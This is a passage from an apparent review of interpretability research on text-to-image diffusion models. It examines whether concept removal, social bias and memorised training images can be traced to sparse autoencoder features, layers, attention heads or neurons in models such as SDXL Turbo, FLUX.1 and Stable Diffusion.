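Cassano and colleagues write that the method guarantees in-distribution activations. Each activation comes from the model, but the arrangement is new. For example, a patch of sky may end up in the middle of a lawn. Some of the remaining artifacts may come from such combinations.

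The difference was even larger in human ratings than in the vision-language model's. In a study of 150 images, a majority of the 18 annotators saw artifacts in 90.7% of SAEmnesia's images, 10.0% of those with replaced patches and none from the unaltered model. Qwen2-VL-7B's rates for the three groups were 39.5%, 14.0% and 10.0%. Its rate for SAEmnesia was less than half the annotators' rate, so the 49.8% in the main test is probably too low.

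In a second study, 26 people compared 47 pairs of pictures and gave 1,183 valid judgements. They clearly preferred patch replacement, choosing it in 74.8% of judgements, compared with 3.6% for steering with SAEmnesia. In another 19.5% they rated both pictures as bad, and in 2.1% both as good. The paper's headline preference of 95.5% excludes these ties.

### Why removal failed in SDXL Turbo

In SDXL Turbo, steering removed 13.9% of the target objects and patch replacement removed 14.4%. Even these low figures probably overstate the effect, because the classifier failed to recognise the other objects, which nobody was trying to remove, about as often (14.4% with steering and 13.9% with patch replacement).

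This is probably because Cassano and colleagues intervened in the block that Surkov and colleagues had linked to colour and texture, after earlier blocks had already shaped the objects. Steering did affect the pictures, causing artifacts in 61.0% of them, but it left the objects recognisable.

Patch replacement also failed there, even though it swaps whole activations and keeps them close to the normal range. If the features marked the objects correctly, neither a badly chosen steering direction nor off-distribution activations can explain why the objects remained. The block seems to have too little influence on which object appears.

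Results from an earlier block support this explanation. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, applied SAeUron's method to SDXL Turbo's composition block, just before the bottleneck. The method removed 93.7% of the target objects, while the classifier still recognised 98.3% of the other objects. In preliminary experiments, this block had also worked better than the other blocks for removing objects.

However, Baker changed more than the block. The classifiers were trained on SDXL Turbo's own pictures, and the edit subtracted only the selected features' change from the original activation. Baker also didn't report an artifact rate. The study's FID compares edited and unedited pictures for 1,000 prompts, but only 50 of those prompts name the target, so it could hide damage to the pictures made from those 50. Still, 93.7% of targets were missed, compared with 1.7% of other objects, and that difference is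 too large for general damage to the model to explain.

SAEmnesia was much less selective on SDXL Turbo. It raised removal to 63.6%, but the classifier then missed 54.8% of the objects that should have remained, so most of the apparent removal could be general damage or classifier error.

### Detecting a concept and controlling it

Cassano and colleagues conclude that detecting a concept is different from controlling it, and that sparse features are "not inherently suitable as control knobs". The distinction is sound. Surkov and colleagues found a feature that responded to pavilions but did not have the expected effect on the picture.

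The success of patch replacement shows that the features can find the horse and that the activations in that area help to draw it. It doesn't isolate what the features themselves contribute, so it doesn't rule out a causal role for them. Replacing a patch removes everything the layer represents at that position, including fur, lighting and background. A segmentation model that outlined the horse could provide the same mask without using any SAE features.

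Failed steering is also weak evidence against a causal role, because changing the strength or the selection of features can change the result completely. Baker's method, ESSI, selects features using outlines of the object. It then sets their strength either automatically or by generating pictures at several strengths and keeping the best. The automatic setting is the weakest edit that makes a linear probe at the same block miss the concept in at least 95% of the positions where it had detected it.

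For birds, the automatic setting appears to have been γ = 0, which is ordinary ablation. The average of removal and object retention was 0.51, about the same as the 0.50 from doing nothing. Using the same features with the strength found by search raised the average to 0.995. Someone who tried only ablation would have concluded that these features had almost no role in generating birds.

ESSI's features for humans scored 0.51 at both settings, so strength was not the main problem. SAeUron's features for humans, from the same block, scored 0.91 and 0.87, so the concept could be controlled at that block, but ESSI had selected the wrong features. The choice of features also made a large difference when Mazur and colleagues used graph-guided steering on FLUX.1.

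The automatic settings removed only 67.6% of the targets, averaged over all 20 objects, which also shows why a local test of removal is not enough. Even if a probe no longer finds a concept at one block, later blocks still receive the prompt and may restore it.

If suppressing a feature failed to remove a concept, that would be evidence against the feature causing the concept, provided the edit kept activations close to normal, was made in a block known to affect the concept, and accounted for other parts of the model that could produce the concept instead. Even then, the result would show only that the feature was unnecessary in the images tested, and the feature could still be enough to produce the concept.

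A successful removal also needs a control, because changing unrelated features by the same amount in the same positions might make the horse unrecognisable too.

An edit is less likely to add a concept by accident than to remove one, so Baker took pictures of other objects and added the same features where the original object stood. Baker then divided the change in the classifier's score for the new concept by the average change for the other 19 objects. SAeUron's features gave a ratio of about 2.5 at the strengths found by search, so they usually changed the score for the intended concept more than the scores for others. For rabbits the ratio was only 0.9, which means the scores for other objects changed slightly more, on average, than the score for rabbits. The ratio counts increases and decreases alike, so it can't show how often the new object appeared.

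## Can social bias and memorised training images be located inside the network?

Image generators have drawn nearly every engineer as a man and returned almost exact copies of photographs from their training data, without being asked to do either. Bias shows up only across many pictures, while memorisation concerns individual ones. Researchers have tried to trace both to particular features, layers, attention heads or neurons. They have found small parts of the network that can change each behaviour, but this is weaker evidence of where the behaviour comes from than it first seemed.

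### Rebalancing faces from the bottleneck

Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for features that cause bias in faces generated by P2, which takes no prompt, and by Stable Diffusion, prompted with an occupation. Their method, DiffLens, trains a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on activations at the U-Net's bottleneck. To find the features for "female", they trained a small classifier to estimate the probability that a face is female. They scored each feature much as in attribution patching, multiplying the difference between its activation and a baseline, such as zero, by the average gradient of that probability between the two. If a feature goes from 0 to 4 and each unit raises the probability by 0.05 on average, it scores 0.2. They added up the scores over 1,000 generated images per attribute and kept the features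 with the highest totals.

During generation, they multiplied these features by a constant (for example, 1.4 to 1.5 for gender and 3 for old age). For age and race, the program picked one group at random for each batch of pictures and strengthened only that group's features. They measured imbalance as the distance between the groups' actual shares and equal shares. With two groups, a 66:34 split gives 0.226, P2's score for gender.

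| Model and attribute | Imbalance before | Imbalance after | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P2, gender | 0.226 | 0.002 | 33.38 | 31.93 |
| P2, age | 0.592 | 0.401 | 33.38 | 31.71 |
| P2, race | 0.718 | 0.447 | 33.38 | 33.47 |
| Stable Diffusion, gender | 0.564 | 0.046 | 120.06 | 112.83 |
| Stable Diffusion, age | 0.752 | 0.049 | 120.06 | 99.17 |
| Stable Diffusion, race | 0.558 | 0.401 | 120.06 | 119.86 |

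Image quality, measured by FID (lower is better), stayed about the same or improved. Race was the hardest attribute to balance. In Stable Diffusion, fine-tuning the weights reduced the imbalance to 0.198 and another steering method reduced it to 0.175, both much better results than DiffLens achieved. The Stable Diffusion results are averages over only four occupations.

An ablation study for gender in P2 tested the contributions of the gradient score and the SAE dictionary. Choosing the SAE features with the highest activations made the imbalance worse (0.303). Using the gradient score to choose individual neurons reduced the imbalance to 0.072 but raised the FID to 41.68. Using the same score to choose SAE features reduced the imbalance to 0.002, with an FID of 31.93. The gradient score was therefore mostly responsible for finding what affects gender, while the dictionary mainly preserved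 image quality.

The selected features included short hair, moustaches and faces in profile. The profile feature affected both age and gender, apparently because the model often draws older men in that pose.

These results show that a few features can push a face towards one group. They are weaker evidence that the same features cause the original imbalance, because for age and race the new balance comes largely from the program's random choice of group. The experiments also covered only the bottleneck, so they cannot show that bias arises there rather than elsewhere. Intervening in other places can also reduce bias. Zaleska and colleagues reduced gender, age and race bias by intervening on self-attention layers. *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a method that steers features of the text encoder, which runs before the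 denoising network.

### Searching for stereotypes in diffusion transformers

Diffusion transformers have no bottleneck, so Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRFLOW*, had to search for places to intervene. They ran FLUX.1[dev] and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium on pairs of prompts that named the same occupation but a different gender or race, starting both runs in a pair from the same noise. They then copied one layer's output for the image tokens from the second run into the first, and measured how similar the resulting image was to the second run's image (1 − LPIPS).

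In FLUX.1[dev], the scores peaked at layers 2, 18, 26 and 54. In Stable Diffusion 3, the peaks were less distinct, and the researchers selected layers 0, 1, 3, 19, 21 and 22. They call these layers "semantic binding hubs".

The attention patterns suggested that different layers have different roles. In FLUX.1[dev], layer 2 spreads attention across the whole picture, which the paper interprets as setting the picture's structure. Image tokens take in the most information from the word for gender or race at layer 18, and layer 54 spreads information across the picture again. Layer 26 shows little attention activity, and any role assigned to it is a guess. These descriptions are based on attention weights and the size of value vectors, which do not provide the causal evidence that patching does.

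Even the patching results don't settle whether stereotypes enter at these layers. First, LPIPS compares whole pictures, so a layer that copies the pose or background can score highly without controlling gender. Second, the prompts specify gender or race, whereas a stereotype appears when the prompt leaves it open. The experiment traces how a word such as "female" affects the picture, but the tendency to draw engineers as men could arise through a different mechanism.

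Chen and colleagues patched only the early part of the run, at noise levels from 1.0 down to 0.7, because earlier work suggested that high-level attributes form then. They did not compare this window with later ones, so the timing is an assumption. When Sammani and colleagues changed prompts partway through a run, they could usually still add gender until around the middle.

FairFlow, the correction method, learns one steering vector for each hub layer. Training adjusts the vectors so that a run for one group produces activations and outputs like those of a run for the other, and penalises large vectors. During generation, the method adds the vectors to the image tokens in the early steps, then rescales each activation to its original length. Untrained vectors, computed as the difference between the two runs' activations, had almost no effect on fairness.

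The fairness score runs from 0, when every picture shows the same group, to 1, when the groups are equally common. For two groups, it is twice the smaller group's share. On 100 occupations not used to develop the method, the gender score in FLUX.1[dev] rose from 0.084 to 0.600, so the smaller group's share rose from about 4% to 30%. The race score rose from 0.164 to 0.489. The match between pictures and prompts barely changed; in the gender test, the CLIP score fell from 0.712 to 0.704.

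A comparison in Stable Diffusion 3 tests whether the hubs are special.

| Layers steered | Gender | Race | Gender and race together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.113 | 0.176 | 0.156 |
| Hubs | 0.597 | 0.656 | 0.494 |
| Random | 0.430 | 0.506 | 0.398 |

Steering random layers achieved about two thirds of the improvement that steering the hubs did, and preserved image quality slightly better. Chen and colleagues take the hubs' better scores as firm support for their account. The hubs do seem to be good places to steer, but many other layers can also shift the balance.

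They also propose a feedback loop, in which a picture that is becoming stereotyped changes the text tokens, which then reinforce the stereotype. In Stable Diffusion 3, the text activations for a neutral prompt soon became more like those for the stereotyped prompt than those for its opposite. That alone could reflect associations already in the text encoder. Steering only the image tokens moved the text activations in the opposite direction, which is better evidence because it shows that the image does influence the text. To find out whether this influence makes the final picture more biased, an experimenter could stop the text tokens from attending to the image and count the groups again.

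### A few neurons that trigger a copy

Memorisation is a clearer test of localisation than social bias because there is a specific picture to look for. When Stable Diffusion 1.4 has memorised an image verbatim, it generates nearly the same picture from the image's caption whatever the starting noise. In template memorisation, only part of the picture repeats, such as the layout of a phone case whose pattern varies.

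Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, looked for the neurons responsible. They searched the value layers of cross-attention, which determine what each prompt token can write into the image. They covered the shrinking half of the U-Net and the bottleneck, since blocking value layers in the expanding half had little effect on memorisation. For each caption, the search works as follows:

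1. Run the first denoising step from several starting noises and measure how similar the predicted changes are. Unusually high similarity indicates memorisation.
2. Silence the neurons whose activations are furthest from their normal range, and keep adding neurons until the similarity falls to a normal level.
3. Switch the neurons back on, first by layer and then one at a time. Keep silencing only those whose return makes the similarity rise again.

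A median of four neurons remained for verbatim memorisation and 21 for template memorisation. For 28 captions, a single neuron was enough. For verbatim captions, silencing the selected neurons reduced the median similarity to the training image, measured by the copy-detection score SSCD, from 0.83 to 0.09. Silencing the same number of random neurons in the same layers reduced it only to 0.80. With the selected neurons silenced, the generated images still matched their captions about as well as before.

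This is good causal evidence that the neurons matter for those captions. However, two neurons accounted for 17% of the verbatim captions, and one of them was involved in copying several different podcast covers. A single activation cannot specify the details of several covers, so most of that information must be elsewhere. Hintersdorf and colleagues wrote that the neurons trigger the copying and other parts of the U-Net carry it out.

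### The picture is still in the weights

If the neurons only trigger the copying, something else might still trigger it after they are gone. In *Finding DoRI*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025), a team that included both of the earlier study's lead authors, tested this on models from which they had pruned the selected neurons. They also tested models pruned with Wanda, which removes individual weights in the MLPs. They searched for text encodings, other than those of the original captions, that would make the pruned model produce the memorised image. These encodings are lists of numbers and need not correspond to any sentence a user could type.

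The table gives the share of memorised images that the model reproduced closely in at least one of ten attempts.

| Model and pruning method | Original caption | Encoding found by search |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, Wanda | 0% | 72% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, NeMo | 6% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, Wanda | 0% | 53% |

The search itself might put the picture into the encoding, which is long enough to carry a lot of information. Kowalczuk and colleagues tested this by running the same search for images that the model had not memorised. It reproduced none of them, and reproducing them reliably took more than ten times as much searching. The result therefore depends on limiting the search, but the difference is large enough to show that the pruned models still held information about the memorised images.

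Pruning a neuron can stop the original caption from producing a memorised photograph without changing the weights that draw it, so a different text encoding may still produce the photograph. Suppose later layers draw the photograph whenever a signal from the text exceeds 10. The caption contributes 11 through one neuron and 1 through the others, for a total of 12. Silencing that neuron reduces the signal to 1, and the photograph disappears. A different encoding could contribute 4 through each of three other neurons, which again makes 12, and the photograph would return.

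### Is memorisation spread through the whole network?

Kowalczuk and colleagues argue that memorisation is not local at all. They searched for encodings of one memorised image from 100 random starting points. Every search succeeded, and the resulting encodings were at least as far apart as their starting points. At the first denoising step, these encodings produced activations that differed from each other about as much as those for captions of different memorised images. The two pruning methods also selected partly different weights for different encodings of the same image.

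This is strong evidence that the network can produce the same picture in many ways. It is less conclusive about where the picture is stored, because different early signals could still converge on the same weights later.

They then retrained all the model's weights so that the encodings found by search produced similar pictures instead of copies. Afterwards, new searches recovered only 2% of the memorised images in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 6% in version 2.0, and image quality did not suffer. Training small add-on matrices instead of the full weights failed. These results fit the idea that memorised images are stored across the network, but retraining everything would also erase an image stored in one place. Retraining one group of layers at a time would distinguish between the two explanations.

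In *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (November 2026), Lian, Cai and colleagues again argued that memorisation can be localised. They compared each cross-attention head's attention map with and without the prompt. For memorised captions, a few heads in the first four cross-attention layers changed much more than the others. Weakening the three heads that changed most in each of these layers greatly reduced copying. Weakening three random heads had a moderate effect, and weakening the three that changed least had almost none.

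The final method removes only the part of each selected head's output that differs between the prompted and unprompted runs. The table gives results for Stable Diffusion 1.4. A lower SSCD score means less copying.

| Layers where heads were suppressed | SSCD | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.512 | 0.301 |
| First four | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| Other twelve | 0.218 | 0.193 |
| All sixteen | 0.069 | 0.174 |

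The first four layers are the best place to intervene, since suppressing heads there reduced copying more and did less harm to the match with the prompt. The selected heads also contained 77% of the neurons that Hintersdorf and colleagues' method found in those layers. But three of the eight heads in each layer were selected, so the same number of random heads would contain 37.5% of the neurons on average.

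Other studies disagree about how few heads are enough. *Dominant vs. Dominated* (2025) ablated heads one at a time and also found that memorisation depends mainly on a small number of heads in the shrinking half of the U-Net. In *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026), however, weakening only some heads in the relevant blocks did not lower the SSCD score for verbatim copies below about 0.3, while weakening all of them lowered it to about 0.1. That study chose heads by how sharply they attended to the word that triggers the copy, so it may have missed some heads that Lian and colleagues' score would find.

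Lian and colleagues tested their method with the original captions and did not search for other encodings that might trigger the same copies. Their evidence therefore concerns how a caption triggers a copy, and it is compatible with Kowalczuk and colleagues' finding that the picture remains in the network when one trigger stops working. The evidence for newer models is also limited, because in Stable Diffusion 3 only 32 of the 500 captions still produced pictures similar enough to the training images to use in the test.

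### Controlling an output without storing its content

The clearest separation between control and storage comes from outside the denoising network. Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, changed parts of the encoded caption in Stable Diffusion 1.4. This model pads captions with copies of the end-of-text token, which CLIP's training uses to represent the whole caption. The encoded padding therefore contains many near-copies of a caption summary.

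Kim and No used 458 captions that reliably reproduce a training image. When they set the vectors for the caption's words to zero, the new pictures still had an average SSCD similarity of 0.42 to the original outputs. When they instead set the end token and padding to zero, the similarity fell to 0.04 and the pictures deteriorated badly. Some of that drop may come from general damage, since the second change removes many more vectors. But the first result shows that the end token and padding can carry most of the information that triggers the copy.

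Kim and No also prevented copying without degrading the pictures, by replacing the padding with exclamation marks and masking the end token. The padding cannot contain the photograph itself, because the text encoder computes the padding vectors from the caption and never receives the picture. Changing these vectors controls whether the denoising network reproduces the photograph, but the details come from the network's own weights. Kim and No point out that Stable Diffusion 2.1, which pads prompts differently, makes far fewer exact copies. Its training data may also explain this, since Hintersdorf and colleagues note that version 2's developers removed duplicates more carefully.

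Similarly, being able to change a bias at one part of the network doesn't show that the bias is stored there. Researchers can rebalance faces at the bottleneck, after self-attention, at FairFlow's hubs and even at random layers. A simpler explanation than all of these places storing the bias is that information about gender passes through many parts of the network, and a strong enough intervention at any of them can change the result. These steering methods also leave the weights unchanged, so the original proportions return when the steering stops.

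To show that one part of the network stores a memorised image, an experimenter would have to change only that part and find that no other route recovers the image, while the model still generates other images normally. Searching for new text encodings that recover the image tests only routes through the text. Another test would add noise to the training image and check whether the altered model, without a prompt, restores it better than it restores similar images it has never seen. If it did, the model would still contain information about the training image even though no caption could retrieve it.
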